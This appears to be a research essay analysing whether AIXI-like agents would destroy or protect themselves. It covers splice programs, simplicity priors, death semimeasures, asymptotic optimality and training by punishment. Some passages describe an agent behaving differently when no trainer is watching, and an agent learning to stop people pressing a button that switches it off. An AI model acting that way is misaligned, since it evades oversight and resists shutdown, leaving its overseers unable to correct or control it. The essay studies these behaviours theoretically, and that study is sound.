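If the laws of physics are computable, one of AIXI's programs can simulate the whole laboratory, including the processor. Whether that program links reward to the processor depends on what it does with the actions it receives from AIXI.

The program might be a *splice program*, which simulates ordinary physics everywhere except at the port where the processor's signals leave for the motors. There it replaces the simulated signal with the action that AIXI has supplied. If the anvil crushes the processor but spares the port and the reward pathway, the simulated processor is wrecked, but the program still inserts AIXI's actions at the port. It therefore predicts that the arm will keep moving and the rewards will keep coming as before.

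Another program might have no splice. In this *closed program*, the simulated processor controls the arm, and the actions that AIXI supplies have no effect. The program correctly predicts that the arm will stop if the anvil crushes the processor, but it predicts the same future whichever action AIXI considers. It therefore adds the same amount to the value of every action. If AIXI gave a closed program 99 per cent of the probability and a splice program 1 per cent, it would choose exactly as if it believed only the splice program.

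V_V, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, described a mixture of the two. The program accepts one more action from AIXI, then lets a subroutine called AGENT, which represents the physical processor, choose every later action. If AIXI's last action is to drop an anvil on AGENT, the rewards fall, and because the program responds to that action, the fall counts against dropping the anvil. AIXI can therefore imitate the processor link for one decision at a time.

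However, each such program has to specify when the handover happens, and picking out one step from about a thousand takes about ten bits. After the handover the program ignores AIXI's actions, so it can't guide later decisions, and AIXI needs another program with a later handover. V_V also asked how AIXI would come to give these programs much weight.

Another obstacle is that AIXI cannot simulate an exact copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments that are *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below. AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. AIXItl has a similar problem, because a full simulation of itself is much too large to be one of the programs it considers. Bensinger concludes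 that two identical agents of this type could meet and never fully understand each other.

This obstacle is less serious for a physical robot, which would run a computable approximation of AIXI. A model can describe a complicated processor roughly, treating whatever it can't calculate as chance. The other difficulty would remain even if a closed program described the processor perfectly, because that program would have no effect on what AIXI chooses.

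### The processor as a useless load

An example from an online forum shows how an agent could have a reason to damage itself if its model doesn't link its processor to its reward. In the example, an engineer studies the circuit diagram of a robot. One chip passes actions to the motors and rewards to the register. A large component on the same power supply draws current unpredictably and gives off heat, and nothing in the diagram depends on its output. The engineer would sensibly remove this component, because it wastes power and a short circuit in it could destroy the chip.

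In a splice program, the agent's actions arrive at the port from outside, so the processor's inner circuits, which compute those actions in reality, have no function. The model still includes their heat, their power consumption and the danger of a short circuit. The future-reward argument then favours removing the circuits, since in the model this makes the agent's reward pathway safer. The commenter who devised the example expected such an agent to cut out the apparently useless parts with great care rather than drop an anvil on the whole machine.

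The agent would also misinterpret changes that did not harm it. If someone doubled the speed of its processor, the agent would see less happen in the world between its actions. Because its model places its thinking outside the world, the agent would conclude that the world had slowed down.

A more detailed model can make the problem worse. An agent with a crude model may treat its computer as a single box that needs power and sends out actions, which gives it reason to protect the whole box. Once its model distinguishes the parts inside the box, some of them may appear to do nothing.

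One reply is that no program can predict its own output before it has finished computing it, so every computable agent must leave part of itself unexplained, and a prudent agent would not tamper with parts it did not understand. Such prudence would protect an agent whose model assigned some probability to the unexplained part having an important function. But if the model confidently predicts that the part has no function, prudence gives the agent no reason to leave it alone.

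A reader called dankane gave another reply in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*. Suppose AIXI notices a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It could make a trivial change to BRAIN so that the two outputs differ at some unimportant moment, and see which of them the world responds to. If it learned that its actions reach the world only through BRAIN, it would predict that destroying BRAIN would leave it unable to affect anything, which would be reason enough to be careful with BRAIN.

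Bensinger thought the scenario reasonable, but replied that AIXI would treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. Treating BRAIN as a tool may be enough to prevent its outright destruction, since an agent will guard the only tool through which it can earn reward. It is not enough in the case of the memory board, where the tool keeps working but the damage makes the agent's choices worse.

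dankane's argument also depends on where the splice is. A program could insert AIXI's actions at the motor wires, at the port, or deep inside the processor. As long as nothing between those places breaks, all three programs predict the same percepts. Only a program with the splice deep inside the processor predicts that crushing the processor will cut the agent off from the world. The agent's experience so far may give it no way to tell which program is right.

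### AIXI can predict that its percepts will stop

Critics sometimes argue that AIXI cannot represent its own end because its programs print symbols forever. The critic in *The Problem with AIXI* comes close to this argument when he describes death as the one thing AIXI implicitly knows cannot happen. Xia responds by proposing to add programs that halt, but AIXI already considers programs that stop producing percepts.

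But AIXI does consider them, because its hypotheses are the semimeasures that Martin and colleagues use to model death. Wyeth makes the same point in his comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, where he notes that even without programs that halt, some programs loop forever without producing more output. He adds that this could be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

In AIXI's formula, a program that falls silent before the horizon adds nothing to a plan's value, because its output does not match any complete sequence of percepts up to the horizon. Even the rewards that arrived before the silence do not count, although they do under the definition of value that Martin and colleagues use. Under both definitions, if rewards are positive, a plan loses value when more of the probability goes to programs that fall silent.

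Bensinger also objected in the comments that a halting program predicts the end of everything rather than a world without AIXI in it. A reader called Cyan replied that AIXI's programs model entire universes and can represent states of the world that do not include the agent. Cyan is right, because a program can go on simulating the laboratory, with the wrecked robot on the floor, after it stops outputting percepts. An agent that cares only about reward also assigns the same value to the end of the world and the end of its percepts.

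AIXI lacks the hypothesis, in a form that could affect its choices, that a physical object computes those choices. Bensinger similarly writes that AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis but not every *indexical* one, meaning a hypothesis about where the agent is in the world. AIXI may therefore be unable to represent why the anvil would end its reward, but it can still predict that the anvil would do so. The objection then becomes that AIXI will consider this prediction too unlikely to act on.

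### Bensinger's simplicity argument

Bensinger bases this claim on the agent's preference for short programs. A program could reproduce all the agent's percepts so far and then stop when the anvil lands. If the stopping is a separate rule, deleting it leaves a shorter program that fits the past equally well and predicts that percepts will continue. The agent has never experienced an end to its percepts, so its history doesn't support the longer program over the shorter one.

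Bensinger argues that adding a special symbol for death would not help, because a program that repeats "DEATH" forever after the anvil lands would always be more complex than at least one program that continues with the usual 0s and 1s. He compares predicting the end of a sequence of numbers to predicting that the next item after 6, 4, 2 will be the word "PINEAPPLE".

Xia points out that endless zeros can be a simple prediction. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, an agent like AIXI should give a high probability to 2, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The critic accepts this, but replies that an agent's experience before it jumps off a cliff will be a complicated record of ups and downs, in which every run of zeros was eventually followed by a 1, rather than a countdown. He asks the reader to imagine getting burned and cut in implausible ways while trying to make toast. Even then, few people would think the universe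 was likely to cease to exist at the next attempt.

Cyan had the opposite intuition about which programs are shorter. A program that has captured the physics of the laboratory may have no separate stopping rule to delete. It predicts that the anvil will crush the camera and the register like anything else. To predict normal percepts afterwards, it would have to treat that hardware as a special case, which takes extra code. Another reader, itaibn0, answered that every program AIXI takes seriously already treats the hardware as special, because the program has to connect the hardware with AIXI's percepts and actions. Cyan replied that the agent can learn that its percepts come from a certain place, but that a program that also exempts this place from the laws of physics adds something false.

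Bensinger's argument applies to programs in which the end of reward is an added rule, as it probably would be in the short, crude programs that suffice for an agent with little experience. Cyan's applies when the program already needs physical laws to explain the agent's percepts, and the end of reward follows from those laws. Cyan's argument is therefore fairly strong for an anvil that crushes the camera and the reward register, once the agent has learned enough physics.

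Cyan's argument is much weaker if the anvil crushes only the processor. A splice program already overrides the laws of physics at the port to insert AIXI's actions, so it needs no extra code to continue after the processor is gone. The simplicity argument is therefore most convincing in the cases that the agent has the most difficulty representing accurately.

### How many bits would it take?

AIXI's weighting makes it possible to say how much a difference in simplicity matters. Suppose only two hypotheses are in play, "reward continues after the anvil" and "the anvil ends reward", and that the second takes b more bits to write down. Its weight is then 2 to the power of −b times the weight of the other. If both predict the agent's past percepts equally well, experience has not changed this ratio, and

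$$P(\text{the anvil ends reward}) = \frac{2^{-b}}{1 + 2^{-b}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{b}}$$

At 10 extra bits, the probability is 1/1025. If the agent's future is worth 100, the expected loss from dropping the anvil is 100/1025, or about 0.1, so the agent would drop it for a guaranteed reward of 0.2. At 3 extra bits, the probability is 1/9 and the expected loss is about 11, so the agent would not drop the anvil for the same reward.

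| Extra bits for "the anvil ends reward" | Probability that reward ends | Expected loss out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 11 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 50 |
| −3 | 8/9 | 89 |

In the last row, "the anvil ends reward" is the simpler hypothesis by 3 bits, as Cyan's argument suggests it could be. A seven-bit change in the hypotheses' relative simplicity separates an agent that would drop the anvil for a trivial reward from one that would drop it only for more than a tenth of all its future reward.

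In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, the agent isn't offered a reward for dropping the anvil. AIXI drops it to find out whether doing so brings a reward. Suppose the agent receives 0.5 per step, out of a maximum of 1, so that its future is worth 50. Under a third hypothesis, "the anvil doubles reward", its future would be worth 100. If this hypothesis and "the anvil ends reward" each take 10 more bits to describe than "reward continues", each has a probability of 1/1026, and the possible gain and loss of 50 cancel. The agent then drops the anvil if the doubling hypothesis is one bit shorter, but not if it is one bit longer.

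So the experiment is attractive to AIXI only if the large gain it might get from dropping the anvil, weighted by its probability, exceeds the similarly weighted loss if its reward ended. An agent that already expects the highest possible reward at every step would never find the experiment attractive, because it could not do better under any hypothesis. Curiosity alone would not make such an agent drop the anvil, even if it saw only a one-in-a-million chance that doing so would end its reward.

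Nobody has computed the true difference in bits. Comparing one program with another would not be enough, because AIXI adds up the weights of all the programs that make the same prediction. Eight programs that are each 3 bits longer than a rival have the same total weight as the rival. Program lengths also depend on which universal computer defines the programs, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that this computer must be chosen to define AIXI's weighting. Changing the computer can make a program several bits longer or shorter, and a few bits are enough to reverse the decision about the anvil.

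The claim that AIXI would destroy itself is therefore an informal argument whose conclusion depends on an unknown quantity. The same is true of the claim that AIXI would protect itself, because even if AIXI could represent the end of its reward, it might not consider that end likely. Similarly, Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers had usually assumed without proof that one altered version of AIXI, which applies the same rules to its actions and percepts, would fail.

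The difference in bits decides which hypothesis the agent favours only while its experience fits both equally well. Evidence a thousand times more probable if the anvil ends reward would almost cancel a difference of 10 bits. Bensinger accepts that his criticism depends on the absence of such evidence. He writes that the criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

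## What an agent can learn about its own destruction while it survives

Bensinger's concession raises the question of whether AIXI could form a concept of death from experience. Since it can't remember its own death, it would have to learn from events it survives, such as injuries, narrow escapes and the destruction of other machines, and then generalise from them to its own destruction.

Some parts of the link between an agent's hardware and its reward are easier to learn from experience than others. After an agent damages a limb or a sensor, it is still running and can observe how much reward it lost as a result. Damage to its processor is harder to learn from because it also changes whatever does the learning.

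### Pain, dead motors and near misses

An engineer can fit a robot with pain sensors that lower its reward whenever something burns, cuts or crushes it. At first the agent receives less reward at those moments without understanding why, but as its model improves, it learns to predict and avoid them. It can learn this without being told which object in the room is its body.

Damage usually reduces reward even without such sensors. A robot that earns 1 per step by lifting boxes with two arms might earn 0.5 after one motor burns out. Xia argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that motor failures should therefore teach AIXI to keep its body intact. Bensinger replies that AIXI might still expect to affect the world in some other way after losing its whole body, much as some people think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete brain damage frees it. A reader asked why AIXI wouldn't think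 it more likely that losing its body would cut it off from the only world in which it can earn reward. The reader's position is stronger, because every motor failure so far has reduced the agent's influence.

Another reader imagined an agent that runs on several machines in different cities that share data. Destroying a machine stops the agent from seeing or acting in that city. Suppose there are ten machines, each earning 0.1 per step. As the agent loses the first three, its reward per step falls to 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7. The simplest rule that fits these numbers predicts a reward of 0 once all ten are gone, although the agent has never experienced that. It can therefore learn about total loss from partial losses, without knowing that the machines compute its choices. The reader claimed only this, and allowed that the agent might still act irrationally about other changes to itself, such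 as cutting the cables between the machines.

AIXI's preference for simple rules also helps it to generalise. Xia says that an agent shown eight deadly things that hurt as they come closer will predict the ninth quite well. "Damage to this body lowers reward" is one short rule that covers fire, acid and falling rocks. A rule that makes an exception for anvils is longer, so AIXI gives it less weight.

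People also learn about death by watching others die. Bensinger says he can do this because he thinks of himself as one mind among many, which AIXI cannot do. One reader proposed putting several copies of AIXItl in a room with cameras and mirrors, and giving each copy access to the others' observations and rewards. After some years, a copy might find that the shortest program for everything it had seen produced its own percepts in the same way as the other copies' percepts. If an anvil then fell on one copy and the others saw its data turn to garbage, they would have a reason to avoid anvils.

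The destruction of one copy does not end another's percepts, and a second reader rightly objected that it gives the survivor only one more input. But that input is informative, because it records rewards that stop making sense when an anvil lands, and the survivor's best program treats the survivor's own rewards in the same way. The copies could learn the body link and the pathway link from this experiment, but they would still plan as though their own future choices came from outside the room.

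Xia's most direct proposal is to let engineers tamper with AIXI in ways that are only just safe, such as by sticking a magnet to a fuse to slow its right arm. After enough of these experiments, AIXI would have an accurate model of how its hardware affects its performance. Bensinger answers that an experiment is of little use if it makes AIXI forget the experiment. Xia replies that the engineers could punish AIXI as it approaches such an experiment, before it forgets anything, but they would need to know in advance which experiments are dangerous.

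### Hutter's reply and people who feel no pain

According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. Hutter's reason is that Cartesian dualism has not been much of a problem for humans, who for much of history believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine.

Critics replied in online discussions that these people also felt pain, which gave them a strong reason to avoid damaging their bodies, whatever they believed about their souls. One critic added that people who cannot feel pain do the equivalent of dropping anvils on their heads. They may blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on damaged feet until they need an amputation.

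Medical reports on people born unable to feel pain support part of this. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who, at six months, bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress at the injuries. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, doctors first diagnosed a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed it for weeks. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development who had injured himself since his first years and had lost a toe and part of a finger. According to *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, damage to the bones and joints of such children typically follows minor accidents and goes unrecognised.

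People can also learn to avoid injury without feeling pain. By the age of five, the British girl no longer bit her fingers, because adults had "taught and reasoned with" her and the sight of blood upset her. A *Case Report* on neuropathic pain describes a woman of 37 who had burns, fractures and injuries to her eyes and tongue as a child, but little else of note in her medical history before she had a child. Other people go on injuring themselves as adults. A *Case Report* on joint disease describes a man of 42 who often burned his fingers on cigarettes, and whose joints deteriorated in his thirties after repeated small injuries. Dogs cannot be taught by reasoning, and *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* reports fractures and burns in two littermates that did not react to painful stimuli.

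The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists accumulated injuries among the causes of reduced life expectancy in children with congenital insensitivity to pain. *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* cites older observations that almost 20 per cent of children with one form of the condition died before age three. But children with this form also sweat very little and can die of overheating, so the figure does not isolate the effect of feeling no pain. Their prospects have since improved considerably with earlier diagnosis and close supervision.

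Case reports probably also exaggerate the danger of being unable to feel pain, because doctors mostly meet these patients when they are hurt. Pain matters a great deal, as the critics say, but some people can learn caution without it. They seem to learn more slowly, with more injuries and more help from others.

Fear of pain also doesn't fully explain why people who believe in a soul protect their bodies. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a reader pointed out that religious people wear helmets, go to hospital and spend a lot of money to stay alive, which is more than a religious ban on suicide requires. Hutter's comparison shows that a false theory of the mind is compatible with prudent behaviour, but not that the same theory would be harmless in an agent with no pain, no teachers and no inherited fear of heights. This objection doesn't defeat AIXI, since engineers can supply a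 pain signal that a Cartesian agent can learn from.

### Three objections to training by punishment

Hutter has suggested that a human trainer could watch AIXI and press a button to reward or punish it. If the trainer lowers AIXI's reward a little whenever it starts to lift the anvil, AIXI will learn to leave the anvil alone without needing to understand why. Bensinger raises three objections to this plan.

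One problem with training an agent to avoid destruction is that the trainers teach it what they think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Imagine that they press a button to punish the agent when it approaches fires and cliffs, but have never considered a magnetic field that would wipe its memory. An agent that has learned exactly when the trainers press the button will correctly predict that they won't press it near the magnet. Better predictions won't help it avoid the magnet, because it is predicting what the trainers will do.

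The best reply is to have sensors trigger the punishment. A temperature sensor inside the robot detects overheating even if no one foresaw the cause. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the engineers still have to decide what the sensors measure. Defenders of AIXI also point out that children learn about danger from parents who are imperfect judges of it.

Bensinger also objects that small, temporary penalties do not teach an agent to fear a permanent loss, because every punishment it has received has ended. If it suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, it may accept some punishment on the way down to find out whether it is there.

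Xia suggests penalties that grow faster and faster as the agent nears the edge. If the penalty is 10 divided by the distance in metres, it is 1 at ten metres, 10 at one metre and 100 at ten centimetres, with no upper limit. But once infinite penalties are possible, very improbable hypotheses can determine everything the agent does. Making a hypothesis ten bits longer reduces its weight by a factor of about a thousand, but those ten bits can describe a penalty far more than a thousand times larger. Xia therefore settles for a very large but bounded penalty.

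Xia's other idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. Bensinger replies that if the agent is too frightened to test this belief, the fear may spread to harmless activities, and if the agent does test it, it will discover that the belief is false.

A more promising reply is that an agent can experience small permanent losses. A burnt-out motor that nobody replaces permanently lowers a robot's reward. A trainer could let the robot ruin a few cheap parts this way, and the robot would learn, without having to believe anything false, that some losses never end.

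Bensinger's remaining objection is that the agent may learn that the penalties depend on supervision. It could notice that the trainer's hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and infer that it can approach the cliff without being punished when the trainer is away. If it tested this, the lack of punishment would confirm the inference.

Automatic sensors help here too, because they go wherever the robot goes. Training also only has to keep the agent alive until it knows enough physics to predict that a fall would crush its camera and reward register. By the time it discovers that nobody punishes it for approaching an unsupervised cliff, it may have a better reason to keep away. This reply depends on Cyan's argument about the laws of physics, so it is much weaker for dangers that would harm only the processor.

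Some jobs make all of these methods hard to use. A trainer can punish a cancer-research robot for going anywhere near a cliff, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement destroys it without any gradual warning.

### The size of the penalty

One speaker in the dialogue thinks that the expected penalty might have to equal almost all the reward the agent could still earn. A critic of the dialogue asked why a small penalty would not be enough, and where the agent would get the idea of a reward at the bottom of the cliff. Whether a small penalty is enough depends on how likely the agent thinks that reward is.

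Take an agent that receives 0.5 per step and discounts at 0.99, so that its future is worth 50. It does not expect a fall to end its reward. With probability 1 − q, it expects a penalty P for falling and its usual reward afterwards. With probability q, it expects no penalty and a reward of 1 per step forever, worth 100. It will stay on the cliff if

$$(1-q)(50-P) + 100q < 50, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad P > \frac{50q}{1-q}$$

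If q is one in a thousand, a penalty of about 0.05 is enough. The penalty has to exceed 5.6 if q is one in ten, and 50 if q is one in two. So the critic is right about agents that think treasure at the bottom is unlikely.

However, a small penalty does not make the agent behave like one that knows it would be destroyed. Such an agent would refuse to jump for any reward below 50. To match this, the expected penalty has to be 50 even if the agent sees no chance of treasure. If the agent thinks trainers punish only one fall in ten, the penalty itself has to be 500.

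Such a penalty works badly once the agent can tell whether a trainer is present. A 1 per cent risk of falling should lower the agent's expected reward by 0.5 whether or not anyone is watching. If the agent is certain that a trainer is watching, the risk lowers its expected reward by 5, which makes it ten times too cautious. If it is certain that nobody is watching, its expected reward doesn't change, so it ignores the risk.

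### Surviving a risk as evidence of safety

Experience can also weaken an agent's belief that it is in danger. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if the probability of death is 0 after every possible history, and risky otherwise. For every risky environment, they use normalisation to construct a safe one that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops producing them.

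If the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's predicted probability of death tends towards zero (Theorem 9). In a risky environment, if the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and its safe twin, the weight of the true one relative to the twin can never rise (Theorem 10). Each step the agent survives multiplies this ratio by 1 minus the risk of death at that step. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only histories in which it is still alive.

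For example, an agent has to cross a bridge repeatedly. It initially thinks it equally likely that the bridge is safe and that each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. After n crossings,

$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{0.9^n}{1 + 0.9^n}$$

| Crossings survived | Probability that the bridge is risky | Predicted risk of the next crossing | Chance of surviving this long on a risky bridge |
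|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Suppose the bridge really is risky, the agent's job has required 20 crossings, and someone now offers the agent a reward of 2 for one more. If its future is worth 100, the agent expects to lose about 1.1 by crossing, so it accepts. AIμ, which knows the true risk, expects to lose 10 and refuses.

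The learning agent's reasoning is sound, though it misleads agents that have survived on risky bridges by luck. If 500 such agents start on safe bridges and 500 on risky ones, then after 20 crossings all of the first group and about 61 of the second are still running. About 11 per cent of the survivors are therefore on risky bridges, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being on one.

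In terms of the simplicity argument, each crossing the agent survives counts for about 0.15 bits against the hypothesis that the bridge is risky. If that hypothesis started with a 10-bit advantage, surviving 66 crossings would cancel it.

Near misses do not solve this problem, however severe they are. If the bridge creaks and sways, the agent may learn a lot about creaking bridges, but the safe twin, on which the bridge never collapses, predicts the same creaks as the hypothesis that it sometimes does. To choose between the two hypotheses, the agent has to rely on how simple it finds each one, or on evidence from elsewhere, such as the wreckage of other robots under the bridge.

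Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's predictions along the actions it takes converge to those of the safe twin, so its predicted probability of death tends towards zero even though the danger is real. Martin and colleagues prove this by showing that the expected squared differences between the two sets of predictions, summed over all steps, cannot exceed ln 2 times the length of the shortest program for the safe twin. Because the sum is finite, the differences must shrink to zero. The proof uses AIXI's weighting by simplicity, so it does not cover every agent that learns by Bayes' rule.

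The limit is less alarming than it sounds when the danger is constant, because an agent that faces a 10 per cent risk of destruction at every step will almost certainly be destroyed long before its predictions converge. Theorem 10 matters more in practice because it applies from the first risk the agent survives. All three theorems also depend on interpreting the missing probability as death, which Wyeth and Hutter see no strong reason to do.

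Even so, AIXI need not conclude that it is indestructible. Martin and colleagues describe an agent with one action that is always safe and another that takes it over a cliff. If it only ever takes the safe action, an environment where the cliff is fatal and an otherwise identical one where it is harmless make the same predictions at every step, so their relative weights never change. The agent becomes certain that it will survive if it keeps taking the safe action, but may still believe that the cliff is fatal.

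Martin and colleagues write that AIXI will never jump in this example. That is true of AIμ, but AIXI avoids the cliff only if it already thinks that jumping is likely enough to be fatal. An agent that avoids a danger keeps whatever probability it had assigned to it, whether 8/9 or 1/1025. In the second case, a small reward would make it jump.

### Curiosity and the agent that tries everything

Yudkowsky's AIXI drops the anvil to see what will happen. This description better fits *asymptotically optimal* agents, about which Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. In every computable environment, the value of such an agent's behaviour eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can meet this standard by doing as well as is possible inside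 the trap.

The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true environment offers no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. Under these assumptions, any given event will either happen or become inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. An event remains accessible if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

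The proof shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it steps off a certain ledge 12 times and then never again. Some computable environment matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after a thirteenth step. In that environment, the agent would forever miss a far better option, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies if it stops after any other number of attempts. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37 per cent, and of surviving 1,000, at most about 0.004 per cent.

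Cohen and colleagues also prove a version for agents that approach the best value only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

They leave "destroyed" undefined because the theorem holds for any event that can be specified in terms of the agent's history. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts. They note that either definition might misclassify an agent that had arranged for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere. "Destroyed" can't mean death in the sense of Martin and colleagues, because in this framework the percepts never stop.

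Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer destroy itself. The term would be odd for a chess program, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it had no means of destroying itself. Even a pen gives a person such a means. The proof establishes only that destruction becomes inaccessible, and describing this as incapacitation is an interpretation.

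AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 0.5 to that step never coming. If we divide values by the sum of the discount weights, always taking action 0 is worth 0.5.

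At the start, the agent puts the chance that action 1 already pays at 1 in 4. Trying it once, and going back to action 0 if it fails, is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up on action 1. An asymptotically optimal agent could not give up, because action 1 may still pay later.

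Cohen and colleagues think AIXI can reasonably decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. AIXI could leave the anvil alone for the same reason, if its prior beliefs make the experiment seem too risky.

### Irreversible mistakes and other learners

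V_V, who proposed the AGENT subroutine, argued that any agent that learns by trial and error can destroy itself if some of its mistakes are irreversible, and that the anvil problem has nothing to do with whether an agent can represent itself. Much of reinforcement learning theory rules out irreversible mistakes by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

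Without some such assumption, no learner can be sure of doing well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to heaven and the other to hell. Nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which, and a perfect model of its own processor would not help it find out. If it picks the left-hand action with probability 0.7, it has a 70 per cent chance of reaching heaven when heaven is on the left and a 30 per cent chance when it is on the right. No strategy gives it a better than 50 per cent chance in both cases.

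Assumptions are still needed when an agent can ask for advice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a guarantee for an agent that can consult a mentor, but the guarantee also assumes that the agent can generalise from familiar cases to similar ones. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be catastrophic, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which the paper proves is impossible in general.

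V_V suggested in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* that humans avoid destroying themselves through both innate knowledge and teaching, and that something similar could work for AIXI. The British girl who stopped biting her fingers is an example of teaching. Designers can also let an agent learn over many restarted lives, so that being destroyed in one life can inform what it does in the next.

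Bensinger replied that an agent might drop an anvil on its head for two different reasons. A newborn might do it because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, which more experience would correct. A Cartesian agent might do it because its prior beliefs are biased against the truth, and more experience might never correct that. AIXI's defenders present it as an agent that errs only when its data are inadequate, so showing that it makes an error no amount of data could correct would be a serious criticism.

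The anvil is a useful test, and how AIXI does on it depends on what the anvil would hit. If it would crush the camera and the reward register, AIXI can learn to expect the loss from broken motors, crushed robots and a knowledge of physics, so V_V is right about these cases. Like any other learner, AIXI may still destroy itself before it has learned enough.

More experience does not correct AIXI's mistake about the memory board. Suppose that engineers remove the board for a thousand steps, put it back, and give AIXI a complete record of what happened. The record shows that the robot pulled the wrong lever about half the time and earned 1.01 for each correct pull. A program that takes AIXI's actions as inputs fits this record perfectly. The wrong pulls account for the low reward, and because they are inputs, the program does not have to account for why the robot made them. AIXI still assumes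 that it would pull the correct lever every time, so it still values removing the board at 101, however often the engineers repeat the experiment.

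## Which parts of itself the agent has reason to protect

The robot that sheds its memory board may still guard its power cable, because it predicts that losing the cable, unlike losing the board, would reduce its reward. To protect a part, an agent would give up at most as much reward as it predicts it would lose if the part were damaged. If the agent plans as AIXI does, it predicts no loss from damage that would only make its choices worse.

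### The power supply

An online thought experiment describes an AIXI-like agent that tries to maximise the number of objects called Grues, summed over time with a cutoff or a discount. At each step, the agent outputs 1 to create a Grue or 0 to destroy one, and it observes the time and the number of Grues. After the agent has learned how this works, someone installs a button that affects the agent itself.

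If the button cuts the power for one step, the agent sees the clock jump from n to n + 2 and doesn't experience being off. This may not reduce its utility if its utility counts Grues only at the steps it observes. But Grues may decay or be stolen while the agent is off. If it adds one Grue at each step it is running and three vanish at each step it is off, every press leaves it with four fewer Grues than it would have had. It will therefore learn to stop people pressing the button. According to the thought experiment, it would then extend the lesson to power surges and knocks, and so end up protecting itself without knowing what it is.

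One reader objected that AIXI can't care about Grues. It maximises the reward in its percepts, and Grues are at most hidden parts of a program that predicts those percepts.

AIXI measures time by its own percepts, and it receives none while it is off. If it receives a reward of 1 at every step it is running, its rewards before and after a pause are still 1, 1, 1, so it loses nothing, whether the pause lasts a minute or a year. A pause matters only if it changes later rewards. If boxes pile up while a lifting robot is off, and this halves its next ten rewards from 1 to 0.5, the robot loses about 4.8 in discounted reward at a discount factor of 0.99. A pause can also increase an agent's discounted reward. A robot that receives 0.5 per step at night and 1 per step by day does better, by its own count, if someone switches it off every evening and on every morning.

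Practice with a power button teaches AIXI to protect its power supply only if interruptions have reduced its reward. AIXI then has to generalise from temporary interruptions to a permanent one, which is easier if longer interruptions have reduced its reward more.

### The decision algorithm

The button might instead reverse the agent's decisions, so that the agent outputs 0 when it would have output 1. Flipping the agent's utility function has the same effect. The agent now destroys Grues, but it has no reason to guard the button because it can't tell that the button does anything. In its record, a Grue disappeared after every 0 and a new one appeared after every 1, as its model predicts.

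Some readers doubted this. One argued that any effective agent would notice Grue numbers falling after someone pressed the button. The author replied that the agent knows exactly why they fell, because it output the zeros that destroyed them, but doesn't care why it output those zeros.

Another reader suggested that AIXI would come to believe in an entity that creates or destroys Grues depending on the position of a switch, and would then protect the switch. This entity is a good description of AIXI's hardware, but including it in a program only adds a prediction of AIXI's own outputs. AIXI's programs receive those outputs as inputs, so a program gains no weight by predicting them and loses weight for the extra length. Cole Wyeth has suggested an altered AIXI that might do better.

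The same happens with reward in place of Grues. If output 1 earns a reward of 1 and output 0 earns nothing, a permanent reversal would leave the agent with 0 at every step. But the agent predicts a value of 100 with or without the reversal, so it would itself press the button for a reward of 0.01.

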